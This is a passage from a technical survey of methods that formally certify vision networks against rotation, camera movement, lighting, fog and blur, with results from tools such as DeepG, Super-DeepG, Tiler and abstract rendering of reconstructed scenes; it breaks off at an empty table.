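Even the exact correction leaves a band 0.55 wide, only slightly narrower than the plain interval from 0.2 to 0.8, because one straight line can't fit a peak. Splitting the range at k = 1 and fitting lines to each half solves this, giving exact bounds of 0.2 + 0.6k on the left and 1.3 − 0.5k on the right. The same split helps plain intervals much less, since they still run from 0.2 to 0.8 on the left and from 0.3 to 0.8 on the right. Reducing their width to 0.01 would take 110 pieces.

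Each extra cell only tightens the shift and requires another evaluation of the pixel formula, while each extra piece of the range requires its own lines and its own run of the network verifier. A reviewer of the DeepG paper (NeurIPS 2019) suggested accepting a looser shift and splitting the range more finely instead. The reviewer later accepted the reply that tight lines were worthwhile because running the verifier takes much longer than computing the pixel bounds. For a residual network with 312,000 neurons, the verifier took 528 seconds per image and the pixel bounds took about 25. But on smaller networks the pixel bounds can be the slow part, and Yang and colleagues identify them as the main bottleneck of the earlier tools.

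### Intervals fast enough for training

Yang and colleagues returned to intervals and made them very fast to compute. The interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the image's size, but not on the image's content, so their program computes the weights once for a range of angles and reuses them for thousands of images on a graphics processor (GPU). It also skips the weights that are zero, which are typically more than 99% of the total.

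The paper's small example shows why the interval bounds are loose. It scales a 3 by 3 image by up to 2% in either direction. The top-left pixel has the value 0.55, and its neighbors are darker. A weighted average of these pixels can't exceed 0.55, but the interval method gives an upper limit of 0.57. This is because it lets every weight take its largest value at the same time, although the weights can never add up to more than 1.

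The method compensates by using very narrow pieces. For rotation of CIFAR-10 photographs by up to 10 degrees in either direction, each piece is 0.0002 degrees wide, so one image needs 100,000 of them. The program still took less than half a second per image.

This speed allows *certified training*, in which the training process includes the verifier's bounds. For each image, the program picks a random angle in the range and a narrow window around it, then bounds the network's outputs over the window. It forms a worst case from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each other class. The quantity that training minimises is

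$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(x_\theta),\,y\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(x_{\theta\pm\nu}),\,y\big),$$

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, $x_\theta$ is the image rotated by the random angle θ, $\hat f(x_{\theta\pm\nu})$ is the worst case over the window, and y is the correct label. The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, so the network first learns to classify and then learns to be easy to certify.

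On the same CIFAR-10 task, certified training raised certified accuracy to 63.2%, from 0.04% for a network trained only on randomly rotated copies. Clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) fell from 83.7% to 80.5%. Adding ordinary pixel-noise intervals around the rotated copies gave lower clean and certified accuracy than certified training, at 62.2% and 46.4%, because equal noise in every pixel describes a rotation poorly.

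Yang and colleagues also trained a network that estimates a steering angle from road images and verified it for rotations of up to 2 degrees. Its average error was 5.4 degrees on the original images, and its average certified worst-case error was 8.1 degrees. A network with ordinary training had an average error of 6.1 degrees, but its certified range of outputs was 180 degrees wide, which covers every possible answer. The second network's bounds are too loose to show whether these rotations actually cause large errors.

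### Two lines for each bound

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, took the opposite course and made each bound tighter. Their upper bound is the minimum of several lines, and their lower bound is the maximum of several lines. In the one-pixel example, the upper bound becomes

$$\min(0.2 + 0.6k,\; 1.3 - 0.5k),$$

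which follows the peak exactly without splitting the range. The lower bound stays at 0.2 + 0.05k. The verifier needs a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the region must include everything between the two low ends. The result is a triangle with half the area of the earlier band.

The verifier runs once on the whole range, but it must handle the extra constraints. Batten and colleagues used a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which is more precise than DeepG's but much slower on large networks. In a test on 50 MNIST digits without splitting, using two lines per bound raised the share certified for a small convolutional network from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees. Average time fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds because tighter bounds more often let the verifier reach a result before the 30-minute limit.

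With splitting, bounding a pixel's value with two lines is only slightly better than using one. For a combined rotation and shear of CIFAR-10 images, DeepG certified 54.2% of the correctly classified images. Batten and colleagues certified 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with two, so nearly all the gain over DeepG came from the better verifier. Two lines help most when a pixel's value has one sharp bend, and less when it has many.

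### Super-DeepG

In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues rebuilt DeepG for GPUs under the name Super-DeepG. They replaced its linear program with a direct calculation. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move up and fit better. For each sample, the tool therefore computes the best line through that point that stays below the others, and then keeps the best of these lines. In place of DeepG's step-by-step search, it uses a fixed grid of N equal cells, with

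$$N \ge \frac{L\,w}{2\varepsilon},$$

where w is now the width of the piece and ε the tolerance. For the pixel above, a tolerance of 0.01 requires 55 cells. Since no cell has to wait for another, the GPU can process all cells and all pixels together.

Cohen and colleagues compared the tools on several networks. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Rotation and network | Clean accuracy | Tool | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
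|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | DeepG | 98% | 211 |
| | | Super-DeepG | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10°, DeepG's network | 74% | DeepG | 65% | 2,390 |
| | | Super-DeepG | 65% | 7.6 |
| | | Fast intervals | 23% | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10°, certified training | 80.5% | Super-DeepG | 63.1% | 0.97 |
| | | Fast intervals | 63.2% | 1.04 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5°, no geometric training | 59% | Super-DeepG | 18% | 3.7 |
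| | | Fast intervals | 10% | 10.9 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5°, certified training | 26.0% | Super-DeepG | 13.0% | 1.28 |
| | | Fast intervals | 13.1% | 0.79 |

Super-DeepG was about 315 times faster than DeepG on CIFAR-10, but it ran on a GPU and DeepG ran on a CPU. Yang and colleagues timed DeepG at 78 seconds per image for the same task on their own hardware, which would make the speedup about tenfold. Reducing Super-DeepG's samples per piece from 1,000 to 10 cut its time to 1.9 seconds without losing any certificates.

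The results support the reviewer's suggestion to split the range more finely. With 6-degree pieces on MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the digits, compared with the 91% that Batten and colleagues had reported for two lines per bound. With 1-degree pieces, it certified every digit that the network classified correctly, or 98% of the total. With 250 cells and 10 samples per piece instead of 14,500 and 1,000, its time also fell from 1.14 to 0.40 seconds per image.

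Useful results therefore no longer require certified training, but it still matters. On TinyImageNet, the network without geometric training is far more accurate and also has a higher certified accuracy. However, less than a third of the images it classifies correctly can be certified, compared with half for the network with certified training. The advantage of linear bounds depends on the transformation. On the network without geometric training, fast intervals did almost as well as Super-DeepG for 2% scaling (35% compared with 36%) and 2% shearing (47% compared with 48%).

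### When the verifier fails

To help separate real mistakes from loose bounds, Balunović and colleagues tried 100 random transformations of each image. The last three columns of the table below show shares of the correctly classified images. "Undecided" means that DeepG gave no certificate and the random search found no mistake.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Mistake found | Certified by DeepG | Undecided |
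|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2% | 10.8% | 87.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2% | 68.5% | 5.6% | 54.2% | 40.2% |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 0.0% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| MNIST, translation ±2 pixels in both directions | 99.1% | 1.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 99.3% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 66.0% |

The first row shows why Super-DeepG did not exceed 65% on this CIFAR-10 network. The network classified 74 of the 100 test images correctly. DeepG certified 65 of those and the random search found mistakes on 8, leaving one undecided. Almost all of the gap between clean and certified accuracy therefore comes from real errors, which a better verifier cannot remove. In the last row, loose bounds are the likelier cause of the gap, although 100 random tries can miss a mistake when four parameters vary. Yang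 and colleagues later used certified training to reach a certified accuracy of 92.6% over the same range.

Splitting the range into smaller pieces usually tightens loose bounds, so an engineer can halve the pieces and see whether more images are certified. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, the fast interval method certified 6% of images with pieces of 0.002 degrees, 19% with 0.0002 and 23% with 0.00002. Shrinking the pieces to 0.000002 degrees raised the time from 44 to 443 seconds per image but still certified 23%. DeepG had already certified 65% on the same network, so the plateau came from the interval method rather than the network. Rounding may be part of the cause, because 0.000002 degrees is close to the smallest difference that the usual 32-bit numbers can represent at these angles. In exact arithmetic, the bounds should keep tightening as each piece shrinks toward a single image.

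Memory can run out before a plateau appears. On the TinyImageNet network without geometric training, the interval method reached 10% with pieces of 0.0002 degrees, but used up all 32 gigabytes of GPU memory with pieces half as wide. Cohen and colleagues report that DeepG and the piecewise-linear method do not scale to this dataset.

### Why more parameters cost more

With d parameters, the range is a box with d sides, and a grid with N cells along each side has $N^d$ cells. A grid of 250 cells for one parameter becomes 62,500 cells for two and about 3.9 billion for four. The correction also grows, because each parameter adds its own term. Cohen and colleagues give the lower correction as

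$$\min_h r(c_h) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{L_i\,w_i}{2N},$$

where $c_h$ is the centre of cell h, and $L_i$ and $w_i$ are the Lipschitz constant and the width of the range for parameter i. DeepG's search saves some work by splitting only the cells that matter, and by splitting them along the parameter with the greatest effect.

The numbers of pieces in each direction also multiply. For shifts of up to one pixel in both directions, pieces of 0.2 pixels give a 10 by 10 grid, so the verifier runs 100 times per image. DeepG took 461 seconds per digit for this range, and Super-DeepG took 1.3 seconds. Both had a certified accuracy of 98% and a clean accuracy of 99%.

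Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, search the transformation's parameters directly for the network's worst output, without the grid or the pixel bounds. The search follows a space-filling curve that turns several parameters into one. Their tool works on networks as large as ResNet-152 and on vision transformers, with full-size ImageNet photographs. However, it refines an estimate of how fast the output can change, and is provably sound only under stated conditions. Zhang and colleagues found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks, but such testing gives a weaker guarantee than proved bounds.

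### What the certificate covers

Each certificate applies to one photograph, so a certified accuracy of 65% on test images gives no guarantee for the next image from the camera. An engineer could run the tool on that image too, but without a known label the proof would show only that the network's answer, which could be wrong, stays the same over the range.

The certificate also covers digitally transformed copies of the photograph, which differ from what a tilted or moved camera would record. The camera averages the light over each pixel, and interpolation then averages neighboring pixels, so the copies are slightly blurred. Enlarging a photograph by 20% spreads the same detail over more pixels, whereas a longer lens would record new detail. The difference may be slight for small angles and sharp originals, but the proof does not measure it.

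The borders are a more visible problem, because when a square image turns, its new corners come from outside the original, where there are no pixels. A rotation of 10 degrees leaves about 7% of the area empty, and one of 30 degrees about 15%. DeepG and, by default, the fast interval method fill these areas with zeros. This is harmless for MNIST digits, which have a black background, but it gives colour photographs black wedges that no camera would produce. The method of Yang and colleagues can also repeat the pixels at the edge of the image, which removes the wedges but only guesses at the missing part of the scene.

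## Certifying against movement of the camera

When software rotates a photograph, each pixel moves by an amount that depends only on its position in the picture. When a camera moves, the shift also depends on how far away the object is. A camera with a focal length of f pixels records a point at sideways position X and depth Z in column

$$u = x_c + f\,\frac{X}{Z},$$

where $x_c$ is the column at the centre of the image. If the camera moves sideways by a distance t, the point shifts by ft/Z pixels. With f = 1,000 and a move of 10 cm, a traffic sign 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels, and a building 100 metres away shifts by only 1. This difference is called *parallax*. The sign also hides a new strip of the building on one side and uncovers a strip on the other, for which the original photograph has no pixels.

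A single photograph does not record depth or hidden surfaces, so a proof about a moving camera needs more information about the scene. Researchers have assumed that the scene is flat, specified its geometry by hand, or reconstructed it from many photographs.

### Flat scenes and turning cameras

If everything in view lies on one plane, the position of the plane determines the depth of every pixel. A *homography*, a 3 by 3 matrix H, then converts one view into the other:

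$$H = K\left(R - \frac{t\,n^\top}{d}\right)K^{-1}.$$

Here R is the camera's rotation, t is its translation, n and d give the plane's direction and distance, and K contains the focal length and image centre. Multiplying a pixel p = (u, v, 1) in the new image by the inverse of H gives three numbers h₁, h₂ and h₃. The pixel takes its value from the point (h₁/h₃, h₂/h₃) in the original image. The division by h₃ accounts for depth. For in-plane rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, h₃ is constant across the image.

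When the camera only rotates about its optical centre, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane, so the homography is exact for any scene within the original view, flat or not. But if a car's camera sits 2 metres ahead of the point the car turns about, a yaw of 1 degree also moves the camera sideways by 3.5 cm, so t is no longer zero.

Durand and colleagues used homographies to extend the piecewise-linear pixel bounds of Batten and colleagues to camera movement. They write H as a function of the change in pose, find where each new pixel falls in the original, and bound its value with fitted lines and a Lipschitz correction, as for flat rotation. For a yaw of ψ, the column to read is

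$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi}.$$

The correction requires a limit on how fast this position can change, and no such limit exists if the denominator reaches zero within the range. This happens at the angle arctan(f/(u − x_c)), where the new pixel's line of sight runs parallel to the original image plane. In their tests, this critical angle was between 72 and 90 degrees, so yaw ranges of a few degrees were safe. The critical angle is smaller for a wide-angle camera, falling to 30 degrees at the edge of a 120-degree field of view.

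Away from that angle, the position changes fastest at one of at most three angles known in advance, so a formula gives the Lipschitz constant. The constant must also include the slope of the fitted line. According to the paper's list of corrections, the code omitted this term until an April 2026 update. Without it, the constant can be too small and the bounds invalid, so the certificate's soundness depends on the code as well as the method.

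The earlier tool handles only flat changes, so Durand and colleagues compared it with the newer one on flat rotation. For 5-degree rotations of CIFAR-10 images, the newer tool cut the average time to compute the bounds from 910 to 99 seconds per image and reduced the area between the bounds by 1%. For 20-degree rotations, it cut the time from 891 to 531 seconds and the area by 7%.

They then tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs. The table gives the percentage of cases certified.

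| Camera movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The table counts proofs, which can fail because of loose bounds or a timeout as well as a weakness in the network. The results therefore may not show the systematic weaknesses that Durand and colleagues see in them. On GTSRB, 178 of the 600 cases timed out. On MNIST, the certified share for yaw fell from 76% over 1 degree to 25% over 5 degrees and zero over 10. Splitting the range might recover some of these certificates, as it did for flat rotation.

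The distances and angles in the table are also nominal. Durand and colleagues had to estimate the focal lengths, and their translation formulas treat the whole picture as lying on the ground, so sideways movement shears the image and vertical movement stretches it vertically. That assumption is reasonable for road markings but not for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse. A traffic sign is flat, but its background is usually at other depths. In the earlier example, a homography based on the sign's plane would move the building by 10 pixels instead of 1.

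The case study used a small network that decides whether a runway is visible in a 32 by 32 image, and it classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. It was trained with random rotations of up to 10 degrees and random perspective changes, but without robustness training. Of the images tested, the verifier certified 16% for translations of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. These are tiny movements for a landing aircraft. If the camera is 15 metres above the ground and rises by 10 cm, the image of the ground moves by at most about a tenth of a pixel at this resolution. The network may be fragile or the bounds may be too loose, but either way the certificates cover almost none of the approach.

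The certificates assume that software has already removed the lens's distortion, so an error in the lens calibration can put real images outside the set they cover. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, padding the gaps with repeated edge pixels instead of black raised the share of images certified from 34% to 42%.

### Scenes described by hand

All of these certificates start from a labelled photograph. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, instead specify every state the scene may be in and a formula for the image that the camera records in each state. The state also determines the correct answer, so the proof can cover every image the formula produces without labelled photographs.

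The example is a straight road with a centreline and two side lines. A network estimates the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from a 32 by 32 greyscale image. The offset spans 80 units of about 5 cm each, and the angle ranges from −60 to 60 degrees. The road's dimensions, the brightness of each surface and the height of the camera are fixed.

The method, called Tiler, divides the offsets and angles into small rectangles, or tiles. For each tile it does the following:

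1. It takes the lowest and highest correct values, l and u, from the edges of the tile.
2. It traces each pixel's line of sight to the road and finds the range of brightness that the pixel can record as the camera moves within the tile.
3. It passes these pixel ranges to a network verifier, which finds limits l′ and u′ on the network's output.
4. It bounds the error by max(u′ − l, u − l′).

The state space was divided into 960,000 tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, and the computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. The bound on the offset error was 12.66 units (about 63 cm) over the whole state space and 2.65 units (13 cm) over 99% of it. The bound on the angle error was 7.13 degrees. Sampling found actual errors as large as 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so much of the worst-case bound reflects real errors by the network, which a tighter analysis could not remove.

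The guarantee covers all positions and angles in the range, but only on this idealised road. Another car, a shadow, worn paint or a bump that changes the camera's height would produce images outside the specification. Covering changes in height would require a third parameter. With 100 steps of height, the same computation would need 96 million tiles and take about two months.

Tiler offers a partial check on real images. Software can search for a tile whose pixel ranges contain a new image, and if it finds one, the network's output for that image lies within the limits proved for that tile. A match does not prove that the camera is in one of the tile's states, because the pixel ranges also contain images that the road cannot produce. If no tile's ranges contain the image, the proved limits do not cover it.

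In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) applied explicit geometry to a landing controller that turns camera images into pitch commands for an aircraft. They argue that learned camera models, which are tested only on samples, have no formal guarantee of matching the real camera. They instead model the camera as a ReLU network whose weights are calculated from the camera's parameters, so a standard verifier can analyse it together with the controller.

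A ReLU network cannot divide by depth exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's position through the image positions of the runway's corners. For each runway edge, the network then tests each pixel to see whether the line between the edge's two corners crosses one of the pixel's sides. The test uses only sums and signs and takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each edge, so a 16 by 16 image with two runway edges needs 34,816 ReLUs.

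To verify the landing, they divided the space of image positions into 4,096 cubes. They calculated how much the controller's command could vary within a cube before the aircraft might enter a stated unsafe region, then used a verifier to try to prove that it varied less. The checks averaged 76 seconds per cube, or about 86 hours for all of them at that rate.

The model reduces the runway to two lines in a black-and-white image, and the aircraft flies at constant speed with its heading fixed toward the runway. The proof covers the next 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each. It does not account for image noise, and the computation required grows with the number of pixels. The proof would not cover runway markings, other lines in view or a crosswind.

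Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extended the idea from two lines to any flat target made of polygons. A set of runway markings, for example, takes 19 polygons. A *geometric generative model* projects the corners, tests which pixels lie inside each polygon and combines the results into a black-and-white image. They train a second network on these images to estimate the camera's position and orientation, and give this limit on its error:

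$$\text{error} \le (\delta+\eta)(L_g L_e + 1) + \varepsilon.$$

Here ε is the largest error on a grid of test poses, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. Of the two Lipschitz constants, $L_g$ limits how fast the generated image changes with the pose, and $L_e$ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. Any pose lies close to a tested one, so its error cannot be much larger than the error at the tested pose.

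The argument has a gap. Each generated pixel is either 0 or 1, so an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel at the edge of the target, and no finite $L_g$ exists unless the image never changes. A bound on $m$, the number of pixels that can flip between any pose and its nearest grid pose, would avoid the problem. With that bound, if every pose lies within $\eta$ of the grid, the error is at most $\eta + L_e\sqrt{m} + \varepsilon$. But the bound needs a proof that covers all poses, since samples could miss the worst case.

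The whole target must also be in view. Up to n wrong pixels add $L_e\sqrt{n}$ to the limit, wherever they occur, but a large object in front of the target or a global change in light can exceed any reasonable allowance. To handle other objects, Santa Cruz and colleagues mask out the parts of the image where the target cannot appear for a given range of poses. This works only if few stray pixels remain in the part that is kept. When they compared generated images of a road sign with those from a real camera, at 640 by 480 pixels, the positions of the sign's corners differed by up to about 3 pixels. Some of the allowance for wrong pixels therefore has to cover errors in the geometry.

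### Bounding every view of a reconstructed scene

No one can fully describe a garden or an airport in polygons, but software can reconstruct such places from photographs. A *Gaussian splat* scene represents a place as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) uses a neural network that outputs the colour and opacity at each point in space. Both represent depth, so their renderings include parallax and occlusion.

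Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, computed limits on each pixel's colour over a continuous range of camera poses for scenes made of Gaussian splats. An earlier method for scenes made of triangles allowed the camera to move but not to turn. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in a second paper with the same main title, extended the method to NeRFs and passed the limits to a network verifier.

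Occlusion is the hard part. A renderer sorts the blobs by depth and blends them from front to back, but their order may change as the camera moves. If blobs of several colours could each be in front, simple bounds may allow the pixel to be white, although no view shows it that way. The remedy is to compare the blobs in pairs. With opacity $a_i$, colour $c_i$ and depth $d_i$ for blob i, the pixel's colour is

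$$\sum_i a_i c_i \prod_{j:\,d_j<d_i}(1-a_j).$$

Suppose two white blobs have opacities of 0.8 and 0.5, and depths of x and x + 1, with x between −1 and 1. Their depth intervals overlap, so interval arithmetic cannot determine which is in front. Sorting the blobs by depth and bounding each step separately gives a brightness between 0.6 and 1.2. But the second blob is always 1 unit deeper than the first, so the brightness is exactly 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. As in the two-neuron example, tracking a shared input tightens the bounds.

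Ji and colleagues report that the method scales to scenes with a million blobs. In one test, a camera circled an object at a fixed distance and height while a CIFAR-10 classifier identified the object. They divided the circle into thousands of pieces, and in the splat scenes each piece was 0.006 degrees wide.

| Object and scene type | Pieces correct in samples | Pieces certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
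| Airplane, splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Car, splats | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Truck, splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Airplane, NeRF | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 hours |
| Car, NeRF | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2 hours |

The low figure for the NeRF airplane comes mostly from real mistakes by the classifier. For the truck, 40% of the pieces passed the sampling test but were not certified, and loose bounds are the more likely cause. The paper's abstract reports an over-approximation error of up to 3%, but some pixel limits were much wider than the sampled range. When the camera moved 2 metres through a scene with pine trees, the average gap between a pixel's limits was 0.27 for splats and 0.23 for the NeRF, compared with 0.06 in the samples. The method also bounds each pixel separately, so the verifier must cover combinations of colours that no single view contains.

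Unlike a homography, these renderings account for occlusion as the camera moves around a solid object. But each certificate applies only to certain views of one reconstructed airplane, car or truck, and Ji and colleagues assume that the reconstruction is accurate. If a vehicle has moved since the photographs were taken, the model still shows it in its old place, and it omits any vehicle that arrived later. The splat version also gives each blob the same colour from every direction, so it leaves out the glint of real metal as the camera passes.

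## Certifying against changes in lighting, fog and night

When only the lighting changes, pixel values change but every object stays in the same place in the image. A short formula gives the new values for changes in brightness and contrast. Fog is harder to model because its effect depends on distance from the camera, and night is harder still because headlights come on as daylight fades.

### Brightness and contrast

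In the earlier formula for contrast and brightness, (1 + c)x + b, the original pixel x is a constant, so the new value is linear in c and b. A verifier can use this expression directly, whereas it needs fitted lines for rotation.

Suppose a neuron subtracts a dark pixel (0.3) from a bright one (0.8), with c between −0.2 and 0.2 and b between −0.1 and 0.1. Taken separately, the bright pixel ranges from 0.54 to 1.06 and the dark one from 0.14 to 0.46, so the difference could be anything from 0.08 to 0.92. Subtracting the linear expressions gives 0.5(1 + c), because b cancels, so the true range is 0.4 to 0.6.

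The only complication is that a camera records at most 1, so the bright pixel is clipped to 1 instead of reaching 1.06. The two ReLUs that express this clipping add a bend, and the verifier's linear bounds around that bend are off by at most 0.06 for this pixel.

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified an Airbus prototype that sorts 32-by-32 greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. They certified 98% of the images for brightness shifts of up to 0.1 and 87% for shifts of up to 0.5. For contrast, they certified 96% for changes of up to 10%, 73% for up to 50% and 21% for up to 90%. Independent noise in each pixel was much harder, with 21% certified at 0.05 and about 1% at 0.1. Every brightness shift of up to 0.1 is also a noise pattern allowed at 0.1, so noise had to be at least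 as hard as brightness, but this doesn't determine the size of the gap.

Their encoding leaves out clipping, which matters for large shifts. At b = 0.5, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 1.3, but a camera would record it as 1. Pixels of 0.5 or less would still rise by the full 0.5, so the overexposed image that a camera would record lies outside the certified set.

A proof for one range also covers every smaller range within it, and a counterexample for one range also rules out every larger range that contains it. Elboher and colleagues used this to skip 59% of the verifier runs for combinations of brightness and noise. *VerifIoU* (2024) uses much smaller brightness shifts, of at most 0.02, for a network that predicts a runway's position rather than classifying an image.

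### Hue, saturation and uneven light

Semantify-NN, the tool that Mohapatra and colleagues built, places extra layers in front of the network to turn a colour change into pixel values. For hue, let h be the position on the colour wheel in units of 60 degrees, so that a full turn is 6. The red part of a pure colour is then

$$r(h) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(h-1) + \text{ReLU}(h-2) + \text{ReLU}(h-4) - \text{ReLU}(h-5).$$

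Red stays at 1 for the first 60 degrees of the colour wheel, falls to 0 by 120, stays there until 240 and returns to 1 by 300. Green and blue follow the same pattern, shifted along the wheel. Each pixel's saturation and lightness determine how strongly it shows the colour.

The bounds loosen at the bends. Pixels start from different hues, so the same shift takes them past bends at different points. A large shift takes many pixels past a bend, and the gaps between the lines add up. Splitting the range keeps most pixels on a straight stretch within each part, which is why it raised the certified hue shift from 21 to 58 degrees in the earlier comparison.

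Each pixel changes linearly with saturation until it clips, and the bounds are tighter than for hue. For the same CIFAR-10 network, the average certified saturation shift after splitting was 0.314 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the smallest shift found to fool the network averaged 0.342. Hue bounds can also be tight. On a traffic-sign network, the certified hue shift averaged 139 degrees and the smallest successful attack averaged 143 degrees.

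The lightness layer needs to compute 1 − |2l − 1|, which peaks at a lightness l of 0.5. In ReLU form, this is ReLU(2l) − 2 ReLU(2l − 1) + ReLU(2l − 2). The formula printed in the paper gives one minus this value, apparently because of a sign error, so anyone rebuilding the layer should test their version on a few pixels.

For rotation, which is much less linear, Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that ordinary splitting would need about 40,000 pieces. They added *implicit splitting*, which bounds each neuron's input on many small pieces, merges the results and then runs the computationally intensive part of the analysis once. In a test on ten digits with intervals of 1 degree, the average certified angle was zero without implicit splits, 30 degrees with 5 and 50 degrees with 20. With intervals of 3 degrees, the average was only 0.9 degrees with 15 implicit splits. Because the merged pieces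 are still analyzed in a single pass, the method must also certify weighted averages of the rotated images.

All these changes apply one setting to the whole image, but a lamp or shadow affects some parts more than others. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* models uneven lighting by multiplying each pixel by a factor that depends on the pixel's position. A simple version is a₀ + a₁u + a₂v, where u and v are the pixel's coordinates. The pixel values remain linear in the three parameters, so the set of changed images needs no over-approximation before clipping. A later section describes lighting changes learned from data.

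### Fog and distance

Fog dims the light from an object and adds its own pale glow. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

Here J is the pixel's value in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. The *transmission* t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, or about 3/β.

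*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) verified a simpler version, in which every pixel becomes (1 − ε)x + εC for a fixed fog colour C. This is the standard formula with everything at the same distance, a fair assumption for a close-up of a traffic sign. For one speed-limit sign, a network kept the right answer until ε reached 0.623. How thick a fog this represents depends on the distance to the sign. Visibility would be about 61 metres if the sign was 20 metres away, and about 154 metres if it was 50 metres away.

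Another network tolerated less haze on the same sign (0.525), although it withstood three times as much pixel noise. An engineer choosing between the two by their noise certificates would have picked the one that was worse on haze. At ε = 1 the sign disappears, and two of the networks that Paterson and colleagues tested gave the plain fog colour the same speed-limit label. A certificate for signs of that class could therefore extend to images with no visible sign.

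The haze set consists of linear blends between a photograph and a plain colour. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, used the same idea for camera shake, blending a sharp image with a blurred copy. Because the blend has a single parameter, verification was much easier than with an earlier method that bounded each pixel separately, and they certified most cases with slight blur. But a half-blend can differ from a milder version of the same change. For example, a shake across five pixels gives each one a weight of 20%. The half-blend gives the original pixel 60% and the other four 10% each, while a shake half as long would give about 40% to the original, 30% to each neighbour and nothing to the outer two.

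### Steering on two simulated roads

In September 2026, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used blends to verify networks that steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At each position along a road, the simulator renders one frame in clear conditions and another in fog, at night or with a low sun, with the camera in exactly the same pose. The perturbation set is the line between them:

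$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{cond}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

Each pixel is linear in the strength s, and no clipping is needed because a blend of two valid pixel values is also valid.

The two roads were a highway loop and a lap of an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear conditions only and another on all four conditions. Verification takes longer for larger networks, so they first trained a large network to imitate a lane-following program, then trained small networks to imitate the large one. The small networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs and control only the steering. A separate controller holds the speed at 20 miles per hour (8.94 metres per second).

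The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres to spare on each side. To convert this distance into a steering limit, suppose that the steering is off by a constant angle Δδ. The error in the car's heading then grows in proportion to time, and its sideways offset in proportion to time squared:

$$y(T) = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta,$$

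where v is the speed, L = 3.005 metres is the distance between the axles, and T is how long the error lasts. With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres. This is the *steering tolerance*.

Ghalan and colleagues call T the reaction horizon. They fitted it on the highway, using the steering error at which the vehicle began to leave the lane on some laps, and reused it on the arterial road. The tolerance depends on T squared, so setting T to 1.5 seconds would raise the tolerance to 1.28 degrees. All the highway verdicts stay the same across a 1.7-fold range of T that includes 1.5 seconds.

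At regular positions along the lap, the verifier bounds how far the network's steering can move from its value on the clear frame. The network passes if the average deviation over the lap stays within the tolerance, even when the strength is set to the worst case separately at each position. Ghalan and colleagues first judged networks by their single worst frame, but this rejected networks that drove well, because brief errors in opposite directions cancel out. They used plain bound propagation and split the strength range into 16 pieces at each position. With four pieces, one case came out at 1.07 times the tolerance.

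The clear-weather certificates are vacuous because they compare the network's steering on clear frames with itself, so the deviation is zero for any network, including one that drives off the road. The other twelve cases are informative. The table gives the largest distance from the lane centre on laps where the car stayed in its lane.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
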